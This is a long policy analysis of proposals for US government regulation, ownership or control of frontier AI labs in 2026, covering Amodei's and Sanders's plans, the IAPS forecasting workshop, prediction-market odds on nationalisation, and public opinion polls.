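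The charge also fits some of Amodei's ideas better than others. Audits and reports cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they burden small firms more. A compulsory wait before using the most capable models for research would mainly hold back the companies that had those models, and Anthropic was one of the leaders in late 2026. The wait could still help Anthropic if it stopped a faster rival from overtaking it.

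Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that people outside the industry should set the pace. His reasons are that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, as Amodei also argues, and that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Other critics think Anthropic wants too little regulation. The October bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). To restrict Fable 5 under that rule, officials would have had to argue that a possible way around its safeguards could cause harm on that scale. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic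 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, says this is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported and that it would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei's November essay instead proposes allowing models to be blocked without an imminent danger and leaving states largely free to pass stricter laws. Bullock likes the essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills.

Sacks and Bullock can both be right about the October bill, because a law can cover too many companies and still give regulators too little power over the most dangerous ones. Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic endorses it, which is a fair test.

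Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval might only lend official legitimacy to risky work. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would avoid the need for such judgements by permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

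### Shares for the public

Altman had been privately raising the idea of government ownership for more than a year before it became a public argument. According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, he pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025 and discussed it again with senior officials in spring 2026. Under the proposal, companies would hand over shares voluntarily, and the returns would pay for public purposes such as a dividend to every household. The talks reportedly included the possibility of OpenAI giving up 5 per cent of its shares in this way.

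Sanders wants far more, and he would make it compulsory. On 2 June he announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes as a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI firms, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans votes, board seats and dividends. Sanders says this would also let the federal government block decisions that could harm people.

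The choice of a tax is probably deliberate. If the government seized half of a lab, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the market price, but courts rarely treat a tax as a seizure. They might make an exception for a tax this large on a handful of companies, so if Congress passed the bill, it would certainly be challenged in court.

Three days later Trump told reporters that pieces of the companies "could be given to the American public", and that executives would come to the White House to discuss it. He said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics. His reason was partly political. If people benefited from AI, he said, "they're going to like it better." Altman also asked to meet Sanders, and the two met. Hajdari, in *Public ownership of AI?*, reports that Altman supported the general principle but not the 50 per cent figure, and Sanders's spokesman said that Altman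 had committed to none of the main points.

Trump had a recent precedent in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 his administration took about 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on nearly everything. Most of the money came from federal grants already awarded to Intel, so officials could ask for shares in exchange for money the company was expecting. They have no comparable leverage over the AI labs, which raise their money privately. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts about 20 companies in which the Trump administration holds shares, warrants or golden shares, so a stake in a lab would no longer be very unusual.

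### What 5, 9.9 and 50 per cent would buy

A government can share in a lab's profits without controlling the lab. Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it sold shares to the public in November, and one day pays out $20 billion a year in dividends. Suppose also that each share has one vote, every shareholder votes, and a proposal passes with more than half of the votes. The last column gives the range of support among the other shareholders in which the government's votes would decide the result.

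| Government's stake | Value | Yearly dividend | When its votes decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $75 billion | $1 billion | 47.4% to 52.6% of the others in favour |
| 9.9% | $148.5 billion | $1.98 billion | 44.5% to 55.5% of the others in favour |
| 50% | $750 billion | $10 billion | Almost always |

A government with a 5 per cent stake can decide a vote only when the other shareholders are almost evenly divided. If more than 52.6 per cent of them support a proposal, it passes even if the government objects, because 52.6 per cent of the remaining 95 per cent is about half of all votes. A 9.9 per cent stake widens that margin a little. But a government that had promised to vote with the directors, as the US government did at Intel, could only help management win close votes.

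With exactly 50 per cent of the shares, the government could defeat any proposal by itself but would need one more vote to pass one. It would usually have a majority of the votes cast, since many small shareholders don't vote. If holders voted only 70 per cent of the other shares, the government would have 50 of 85 votes, or 59 per cent.

The type of share can change these results. Many technology companies give their founders shares with ten votes each. In a company with 100 shares, if the founders held 10 of these and every other share carried one vote, the founders would have 100 of the 190 votes. A government holding 50 ordinary shares would have only 50. Sanders's plan would therefore need to specify the voting rights as well as the percentage. A golden share, by contrast, gives the government a veto but almost none of the profits.

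Even a majority shareholder controls a company only indirectly. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint the managers who decide when to start a training run. A public fund that controlled the board could eventually direct these decisions, but it would be slower to stop a dangerous model than an agency with the power Amodei wants to give it. It would also matter who cast the fund's votes, since a fund that answered to the president would behave differently from one whose directors the public elected. Sanders speaks of votes for ordinary Americans and of a federal power to block harmful decisions.

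Each family would receive little, at least at first. A 5 per cent stake in this imaginary company would pay each of roughly 130 million American households about $8 a year, and a 50 per cent stake about $77. Stakes in several labs, or much faster growth, would pay more. Most labs have no profits to distribute yet. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of a $14 billion loss in 2026 and $44 billion in losses from 2023 to 2029, and calls a stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". This is a good objection to buying shares, but a weaker one to receiving them as a gift or a tax, because the public would lose nothing if they became worthless. However, a government that owned part of a failing lab would probably feel more pressure to rescue it.

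### Arguments about public ownership

Supporters of public ownership disagree about what it is for. Sanders argues largely from fairness. He thinks everyone should benefit from the wealth that AI creates, and that owning half the shares would give the public both money and a say. Spencer Ackerman's concern is danger. If AI resembles a weapon of mass destruction, a dividend does not make it safer, and even a small private holding is hard to justify.

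Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have long argued for a third approach, which they call public AI. Governments would build their own models, answerable to voters and open to everyone, and private companies would keep competing with them. This avoids the legal trouble of taking over a lab. But a public model is a real alternative only if it is nearly as good as the private ones, and keeping up with the frontier now costs far more than most governments have spent on AI.

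Hajdari looks for a precedent in France, where the government nationalised gas, electricity and coal between 1944 and 1946. The electricity industry then had about 200 generating companies and 1,150 distributors, and in Lyon two firms competed with incompatible types of current. France gained from merging companies that all supplied the same well-understood service. There are only a few frontier labs, and they are still inventing the product, so merging them would bring fewer of these benefits.

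Opponents worry most that the government would have too much power. Sacks wrote that he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public, but warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He fears that the government could use a central AI for mass surveillance, to rewrite history and to make benefits depend on approved behaviour. This argument is strongest against a single state-owned lab. A passive 5 per cent stake would give officials little power to do this, though Sacks would presumably call it a first step.

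A small stake would also create a conflict of interest. If Washington had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic in June 2026, the order that took Fable 5 offline would have hurt a competitor of the government's own investment. Even if officials had acted for good reasons, they might have been unable to convince anyone. Equal stakes in every lab would remove the suspicion of favouritism, but the Treasury would then benefit whenever regulators were lenient to the whole industry.

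Amodei wrote in June that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. When a CBS interviewer asked in September whether he would give the technology up to the government, he answered that one government could abuse it "just as easily as a single company could". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes him as preferring "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, though he was unsure about handing the company over. His preference resembles Forethought's proposal for a coalition of democracies. The article objects that a truly democratic process would begin by asking people whether they want such machines at all.

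### Do the labs invite nationalisation?

Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and governments, thinks the industry is bringing a takeover on itself. "I've been telling them for six months we're going to be nationalized," he said in June, describing his calls to other technology bosses. He warned that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". He thinks companies are persuading voters to side with Sanders by claiming that AI let them fire most of their staff, when the real cause may be a stronger competitor. Technology firms announced more than 142,000 layoffs in the first months of 2026.

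Karp gives no evidence that any official was planning a takeover, and Trump's remarks that same week were about voluntary partnerships. But Karp identifies a route to state control that most earlier writers ignored. Aschenbrenner and Bostrom expected officials to act because experts had convinced them that AI was powerful. In Karp's version, politicians act because voters are angry, which could happen even if superintelligence were decades away.

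Critics also blame the labs for comparing AI with nuclear weapons. No private company may own a finished nuclear weapon, so an executive who takes the comparison literally has conceded most of the case for a government takeover. Amodei, who often makes the comparison, said in June that AI was "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so" in its effect on world politics. He also wrote that the most powerful systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes. He wants to treat today's models like aircraft, which private firms build under strict rules, and to prepare for tougher measures later. Ackerman has in effect accepted the nuclear comparison and thinks tougher measures are needed now.

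It is hard to tell whether such language changes what officials do. Executives have talked this way since 2023, but the government's main interventions followed particular events, such as Amazon's Fable warning. Sacks thinks the labs should stop exaggerating the danger. Amodei refuses to treat public fear as a marketing problem because he thinks people are worried about real risks. If he is right about the risks, keeping quiet about them would only postpone the demand for state control until after an accident.

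### What each proposal would need

A voluntary gift of shares needs little more than the agreement of the company and the president, though Congress might have to approve how the government spends the proceeds. Amodei's blocking powers and Sanders's tax both need a law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority, but Trump can veto what they pass unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override him. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that a bipartisan bill was possible but unlikely, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate. A narrow law on testing would be much easier to pass than one that took half the shares of the country's most valuable start-ups.

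## Forecasts and prediction markets

Most people who argue for or against state control of AI have some idea of how likely it is, but few give a number. The organisers of the 2025 IAPS workshop, Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, asked participants for several probability estimates and published the answers in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Forecasting websites publish constantly updated probabilities, but their questions are looser than the workshop's, and some of their markets attract very little money.

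### The IAPS workshop

The organisers listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and two major AI companies. IAPS wanted both groups because forecasters with good records tend to beat subject specialists on questions that resolve within a year but rarely know how the Pentagon or the Energy Department works.

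The three-hour online session followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Participants first estimated each probability alone and wrote down their reasons. They then read each other's pseudonymous estimates and reasons, looked at IAPS's data on 35 past American innovations, debated, and gave final estimates, which the organisers averaged. The protocol descends from the Delphi method, an older way of questioning experts in rounds, but doesn't require consensus. IAPS thought forcing consensus on such a hard question would create false certainty.

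The main question supposed that AIR-10, a system that makes AI research ten times faster, was first developed in the US by December 31st, 2035. It asked for the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire the system, which required officials to control when training started and stopped and to end up with the model.

The average answer was 34 per cent, with forecasters averaging 28 and policy experts 40. Each participant also gave a 90 per cent interval, which IAPS defined as the range that would probably contain the answer of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information. The average interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent, so the group thought a government-led project could be anything from unlikely to more likely than not.

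The 34 per cent figure is conditional on AIR-10 arriving by 2035 and arriving first in the United States, so people who quote it often need to adjust it. If the chance of that is 60 per cent, the chance of a government-led AIR-10 there by 2035 is about 20 per cent (0.6 × 0.34).

The most common argument for expecting a government-led project was national security, especially if China seemed close to overtaking the United States. Four participants thought Washington would rather support private companies than lead, because it believes in markets or lacks expertise. Four others thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. Aschenbrenner thinks short timelines make a government project more likely, because he expects fast progress to frighten officials into action.

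Officials might not be frightened by AIR-10 itself, because a system that speeds up research inside a lab is less obviously dangerous than one that can design a virus. One participant expected the government to "miss the ball on this in the early stages". In 2026 officials were alarmed by AI's hacking ability, which fits that expectation fairly well.

### Leading a project without nationalising a lab

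IAPS also asked for the probability of each form a government-led project could take. The last column shows each form's share of the 34 per cent.

| Form of project | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% | 41% |
| One private lab under a voluntary contract | 9% | 26% |
| One government lab from start to finish | 4% | 12% |
| Nationalisation partway through the project | 4% | 12% |
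| One private lab under legal compulsion | 3% | 9% |

The forecast that the government will lead is therefore more than eight times as high as the forecast that it will nationalise a lab during the project. The government-lab figure could also include some takeovers, because a company seized before the final project began would count as a government lab. Even if every government-lab project began with a seizure, the two rows together would make up less than a quarter of the total.

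The 4 per cent covers only government-led projects, so it is not the group's estimate of the chance that the United States will ever nationalise an AI lab. Two participants thought officials were more likely to take over a company after a training run had produced impressive results, which would not count as a government-led project. IAPS did not ask how likely such a takeover was. The 14 per cent for a consortium is also hard to interpret, because its labs could be public, private or a mixture.

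Participants favoured a consortium mainly because they expected officials to avoid picking a winner among several strong companies. One added that a consortium might need little public money, since Washington would mostly be coordinating. Another mentioned OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start helping it if that rival gets close to AGI first. But two thought company rivalries would make cooperation difficult. Two also pointed out that the consortium category was very broad, which probably explains part of its lead.

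The other forms had more specific problems. Four participants said government labs were too far behind in computing power and talent to catch up. Nationalisation might cause researchers to resign, and there were no examples of it in the historical data. Two participants thought legal compulsion was unnecessary because the companies were already trying to build AIR-10, although five thought it would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

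Three participants also said that the political climate ruled out nationalisation. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025 because Trump has since spoken favourably about public shareholdings. But his remarks were mainly about who profits from AI, so they should raise the estimated likelihood of a government-led project only slightly.

### Who would be in charge

If a government-led project built AIR-10, participants gave a 46 per cent chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, would control it. The policy experts put the chance at 53 per cent and the forecasters at 40. Multiplying the 46 per cent by the 34 per cent chance of a government-led project gives a rough 16 per cent chance of a military or intelligence project, again assuming that AIR-10 arrives first in the United States by 2035.

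The case for the Pentagon was that national security would be the main reason for the project, and that Congress funds defence more readily than anything else. The case for the Energy Department was its more powerful computers and its long experience of running laboratories with private partners. Military control could also exclude foreign researchers, who make up much of the leading labs' staff.

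In the historical data, military or intelligence agencies controlled about 77 per cent of comparable government-led projects. IAPS calculated this figure after the workshop, so participants never saw it. They might have given a higher estimate if they had seen it, since eight of the 11 raised their answer to the main question after seeing other historical figures.

### How little the discussion changed

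Those increases were mostly small. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the average change as fairly small, and participants' first estimates accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in their final ones (an R² of 0.9). The R² alone would not show that the changes were small, because it would be just as high if everyone had gone up by ten points.

Participants did not become more certain either. The average width of their intervals grew slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. The two people with the lowest final estimates became much less certain, with one's range widening from 2–16 to 0–35 per cent and the other's from 0–25 to 1–40 per cent.

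Three hours may be too short to change anyone's mind about how the US government works. The participants may also have disagreed, as the players in RAND's crisis games did, about a question that data could not settle, such as how a future president would react to a Chinese breakthrough.

With so few people, one answer can change the average a lot. If one expert had said 20 per cent instead of 80, the experts' average would have fallen by 12 points, the whole gap between them and the forecasters. The organisers got broadly similar results with three other statistical methods for combining the answers, but no such method can make up for a small group.

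There is also little evidence that methods like this work for forecasts ten years ahead. IAPS cites two studies of long-range Delphi forecasts and one of skilled individual forecasters, which covered only things that change slowly. IAPS therefore thinks the true uncertainty could be wider than 11 to 61 per cent. The workshop's forecast remains the best available, mainly because its participants knew exactly what they were estimating.

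### What the platforms asked

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents, traders as a group treat the event as about 40 per cent likely. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus has no trading and instead combines its users' forecasts.

The longest record comes from Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, a market on whether this will happen before 2030. The probability jumped 15 points when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It was 37 per cent that November and 21 per cent on 1 February 2026.

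Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any AI project as well as any company, and its deadline is the end of 2028. According to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026), Kalshi asks whether the government will have "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030. Octagon AI, which analyses prediction markets, gives a later Kalshi price and the number of contracts traded.

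Three more questions on Manifold show how much the wording can vary: Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* and Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*

| Platform | Event | Deadline | Reading | Probability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Control of OpenAI or its major technologies | Before 2030 | November 2024 | 37% | 67 traders |
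| Manifold | Control of OpenAI or its major technologies | Before 2030 | February 2026 | 21% | 88 traders |
| Metaculus | Control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | October 2025 | 20% | 82 forecasters |
| Metaculus | Control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 4 June 2026 | 23% | 111 forecasters |
| Kalshi | Operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 18 March 2026 | 37% | Not given |
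| Kalshi | Operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 7 June 2026 | 40% | 419 contracts |
| Manifold | "Soft nationalization" of any frontier company | Before 2030 | September 2025 | 78% | 9 traders |
| Manifold | "Hard nationalization" of any frontier company | Before 2030 | September 2025 | 47% | 9 traders |
| Manifold | Ownership or control of a major lab | Before 2029 | September 2025 | 23% | 9 traders |
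| Manifold | "Functional control" of Anthropic | End of 2027 | April 2026 | 14% | 4 traders |

All of these readings predate the 12 June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline, so they do not show how forecasters responded to the strongest federal intervention so far.

### Which figures can be compared

The safest comparison is between forecasts on the same question at two dates. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the chance on Manifold of government control of OpenAI before 2030 fell 16 points from 37 per cent. If the risk were the same every month, the passage of 14 months without a takeover would account for about seven of those points, lowering the chance to about 30 per cent. The other nine points suggest that traders had become somewhat more sceptical, perhaps because the new administration had spent its first year removing rules for AI companies.

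On Metaculus, the probability of government control before 2029 rose slightly, from 20 to 23 per cent, over a period that included the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, the announcement of Mythos and the June testing order. The forecasters evidently did not see these events as steps towards a takeover. In June 2026 they gave a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029, so they appeared to consider government control more than twice as likely as such an agreement.

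The Metaculus and Kalshi questions are roughly comparable, since both cover any AI company or project and the readings are three days apart. Kalshi's question covers one more year. At a constant monthly risk, that extra year would raise the Metaculus figure from 23 to about 30 per cent, still ten points below Kalshi's 40. For both platforms to be right, there would have to be a 22 per cent chance of a takeover in 2029 alone if none had happened earlier. That is conceivable because a new president will take office that January, but the small amount of trading on Kalshi is a simpler explanation for the gap.

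None of these figures can confirm or refute the workshop's 34 per cent. If Washington took over a small, failing AI company for a month, Kalshi's question could resolve yes even if the takeover had nothing to do with AIR-10. If a leading lab willingly built AIR-10 under a contract that gave officials the final say over training, the project would be government-led, but Kalshi might not count it as operational control. Metaculus has also put the chance that a "government project" develops the first transformative AI at 13 per cent. That question uses a different milestone. It also does not assume that the United States gets there first, which is one reason to expect a lower number.

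### Vague rules

Prediction markets need rules for what counts as government control, which is difficult to define. The OpenAI question requires "dominant" control. This would include federal officials holding most of the board seats, the National Security Agency seizing or copying the company's models, or the government forcibly shutting the company down. It would not include OpenAI choosing to work with the government or selling it special access. A takeover by an American state government would also count, though few traders probably had that in mind.

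Credible reports that officials were consistently directing the chief executive's major decisions, or successfully pressuring him, would also count. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at officials' request. One such case presumably does not meet the "consistently" requirement, but the market's author would have to decide how many would.

In the comments on a similar Manifold market, *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, a trader asked the same author whether forcing Anthropic into a federal project to train superintelligence would count. The author's first reaction was yes, and rereading the criteria supported that answer. The trader then decided to vote yes, expecting such a project to exist before 2030, at least in its early stages. An unfinished project would not count under the IAPS test.

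The soft-nationalisation market has much more detailed rules. A company counts as softly nationalised if the government has at least one listed power in two of three areas: management, operations and finance. The management list includes permanent government liaisons inside the company with broad oversight, and the operations list includes federal licences for large training runs. Even a law based on the November proposals of Anthropic's own chief executive, Amodei, with embedded evaluators and a power to block training, could come close to meeting both conditions. Depending on whether the evaluators worked for the government, such a law might settle the market in favour of "soft nationalization", and this possibility helps explain the 78 per cent.

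The Fable order arguably also met the operations condition, because the list includes government approval for any foreign customer. The order lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic met no condition in the other two areas, so the company would still have been one area short.

Another Manifold question, about when the first AI lab will be nationalised, does not count a relationship that only resembles the one between the government and military contractors. Aschenbrenner compared his Project to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, so his best-known prediction could come true and the market could still resolve against nationalisation.

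### Bets on a government stake

A stake in a company is much easier to define than control. Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* sets out Polymarket's rules for 2026. By 31 December, the federal government must acquire shares or something equivalent, directly or through a fund it fully controls, or sign a binding agreement to do so. Plans and suggestions don't count. Shares given directly to American households, perhaps through a dividend scheme, apparently wouldn't count either, because private owners would hold them.

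Market prices have nonetheless varied. In December 2025, *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta*, a question on the play-money market Manifold that also covered xAI, put the chance of such a stake by 2026 at 10 per cent. Kalshi's price for a stake of any size in OpenAI before 2027 was 20 per cent on 12 March, according to Solflare's *Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?*. Polymarket's price for the same outcome was 13 per cent in May, according to Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?*.

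Trump then spoke of giving the public a share, and reports emerged of talks between his administration and OpenAI. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reports that the odds of a government stake in OpenAI rose from 14 to 64 per cent within days, and warns that statements had driven much of the rise. By 14 July the price on Polymarket was 16 per cent. In the autumn Trump still said only "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

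The 64 per cent is not a forecast of state control, because a small stake carries few votes. On the same July day, traders put the chance of a stake in Anthropic at 20 per cent and in OpenAI at 16 per cent. Yet OpenAI had discussed giving up shares, while a source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no such talks.

### Thin trading

The odd ranking of the two labs is probably due to low trading, since people had traded only about $1,000 on each lab by mid-July. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander describes a January 2026 market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month. Several thousand people had put $6 million into it, and Alexander thought they had probably found the best probability that existing knowledge allowed. His confidence depends on well-informed traders having enough money at stake to correct a wrong price, and traders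 in the markets on AI companies do not.

Kalshi's market on government control is smaller still. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts by June, each paying at most $1. The price fell from 43 to 34 per cent on 16 April and returned to 43 two days later, with no news to explain either move. One or two people placing small bets could have caused both.

The long deadline makes errors less profitable to correct. Suppose a trader is sure that the chance of a takeover is 30 per cent when the market price is 40 cents. In June a contract against a takeover cost 62 cents. The trader would expect it to pay 70 cents on average, a gain of about 13 per cent, but might have to wait until 2030 to collect. That is roughly 3.5 per cent a year before any interest the exchange pays, with a substantial chance of losing the whole stake, so few investors would make the trade.

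Prices can stay inconsistent with each other for a long time. In February 2025 Manifold showed a 42 per cent chance that the United States would nationalise a top AI lab by 2030, and a 45 per cent chance that either the United States or Britain would nationalise a frontier lab by 2035. Together, these prices imply that if neither country had nationalised a lab by 2030, the chance of either doing so in the next five years would be only about 5 per cent. Few people who accepted the 42 per cent figure would believe the later chance was that low.

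Metaculus avoids some of these problems, since nobody has to tie up money and more people take part. But its users get little feedback on a question that resolves at the end of 2028, and the 111 forecasters may all be relying on the same few essays. Its figures deserve more weight than Kalshi's or Manifold's, but less than 111 independent forecasts would.

### When forecasts affect the outcome

A forecast could become self-fulfilling in the way IAPS fears only if officials in Beijing treated it as evidence about American intentions. They seem unlikely to do that when its interval runs from 11 to 61 per cent, but a headline would probably leave the interval out. Thinly traded markets make the risk a little worse, because a trader with a few thousand dollars could push the price to a striking level that journalists then report. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this with a market on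 AI control.

A forecast of nationalisation could also make nationalisation less likely. One consideration in the workshop was that companies might contract with the government voluntarily because they feared more coercive measures later. A lab that took a 40 per cent chance of a takeover seriously would have good reason to do this or to offer the government some shares, and either might prevent the takeover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* suggests that close ties to Washington could protect OpenAI from regulation as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

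## Opinion surveys of the public and of AI experts

While forecasters try to predict what officials will do, pollsters have mostly asked Americans whether officials should regulate AI more, slow or stop its development, or give the public a share of AI companies. In 2026, each idea had majority support in at least one poll, though some of those majorities shrink or disappear when the question wording changes.

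Five polls from 2026 supply most of the evidence. YouGov (2026) and Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) come from commercial polling firms, and Verasight names no outside sponsor. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports a joint poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, so its wording deserves more scrutiny than the others'.

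| What people supported or agreed with | Poll | Sample | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be "much more" or "somewhat more" regulated | YouGov, 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | 75% | Not given | Not given |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Required government safety review, not voluntary | AIPI, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | 65% | 70% | 62% |
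| AI is developing "too fast" | AP-NORC, in Pointer, 24–28 September | Adults | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Federal power to block a release "if it is found to pose a risk" | Verasight, 18–19 June | 1,690 adults | 81% | 83% | 80% |
| AI companies must give 50% of their stock to a public fund | Verasight, 18–19 June | 849 adults | 69% | 82% | 59% |

### More regulation

Only 4 per cent of YouGov's respondents wanted less regulation. Opinion on regulation is also stable. Annenberg asked its question in February and March and again in June and July, mostly of the same people. In between, Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump signed the testing order and the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline. The share who said the government had done too little rose only from 65 to 68 per cent, which is within sampling error. Americans can evidently change their minds about AI quickly, since opposition to new data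 centres near people's homes rose from 49 to 61 per cent over the same months.

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent of respondents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79 per cent wanted to keep the rules, so many of Trump's own voters disagree with his opposition to regulation.

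The AIPI poll is the most relevant to the June testing order because it offered a choice between voluntary and required review. Only 22 per cent chose voluntary review, the kind in the order Trump had signed eight days earlier. Another question in the poll still described an order as something White House officials were considering. Asked who should set safety standards, 62 per cent chose the government and 24 per cent the companies.

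### Slowing down and stopping

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting officials to do anything about it. In February, before Mythos, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who hold this view at 63 per cent, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 per cent in September. In a 2023 YouGov poll for AIPI, listed in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 72 per cent preferred to slow AI down. The three polls asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend, but they suggest that the worry predates the incidents of 2026.

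In a Verasight survey run while Fable 5 was offline, 81 per cent of respondents said they would let the federal government block an AI model "if it is found to pose a risk". The question didn't specify who would make that finding, which was the central dispute over Fable 5. When Verasight asked the same people who should have the final say in safety disputes, only 49 per cent chose the government, while 15 per cent chose the companies and 35 per cent weren't sure. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether the disputed model was safe, 30 per cent picked the government, 14 per cent picked Anthropic and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about it.

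Support for a blocking power is broad but probably shallow. That is enough for a politician who wants to pass a law like the one Amodei proposed, but it is weaker evidence of how the public would react if officials used the power against a product that millions of people rely on.

AIPI's poll shows how much support for a stricter measure depends on the alternatives offered. AIPI described a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe, and compared the ban with two alternatives.

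| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or regulatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

An advocate of a ban could truthfully cite 63 per cent support, and an opponent 21 per cent. The answers are consistent because most people rank mandatory safeguards first, a ban second and no rules last. Democrats favoured a ban somewhat more than Republicans did, but they still preferred safeguards by 64 per cent to 26. This ranking hurts the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced development, as long as voters think a milder law is available.

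CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, had similar results. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted the government to restrict it than to promote it. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down unless China slows down too.

### Owning the companies

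The best national evidence on ownership is an experiment in Verasight's June survey. Half the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same sentence with Bernie Sanders's name in it. Support was 69 per cent without the name and 64 per cent with it. With about 850 people in each half, a five-point gap is roughly the most that chance alone would usually produce. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a larger gap among Republicans, with 59 per cent support without the name and 48 per cent with it.

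These are striking numbers for a plan to take half of some of the country's most valuable companies. There are a few reasons to discount them:

- Verasight offered no "not sure" option, though a third of the same people had been unsure who should settle safety disputes.
- Respondents heard no argument against the plan, while AIPI usually gave both sides.
- Of the 69 per cent, 48 points were people who "somewhat" supported it.
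- A "fund owned by the American public" sounds like a savings account. It doesn't tell people who would vote the shares, or that the government would be running anything.

TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big* (2026) presented this as what Americans say should happen, but it would be more accurate to say that most don't object when asked. Many seem to like the idea of receiving money. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults could choose any number of seven policies. The most popular, at 39.9 per cent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend, which involves no public ownership.

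Only one of these polls asked about public operation of AI. The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, published the poll, which one of its writers had commissioned from the Center for Strategic Politics. It covered only Democratic voters. *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that far more of them supported "public ownership and operation" of AI than opposed it. It claims a supermajority for health care and the electrical grid and a slight majority for railways, but does not claim a majority for AI, so support there may well have been below half. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) described the same result as significant support for nationalisation.

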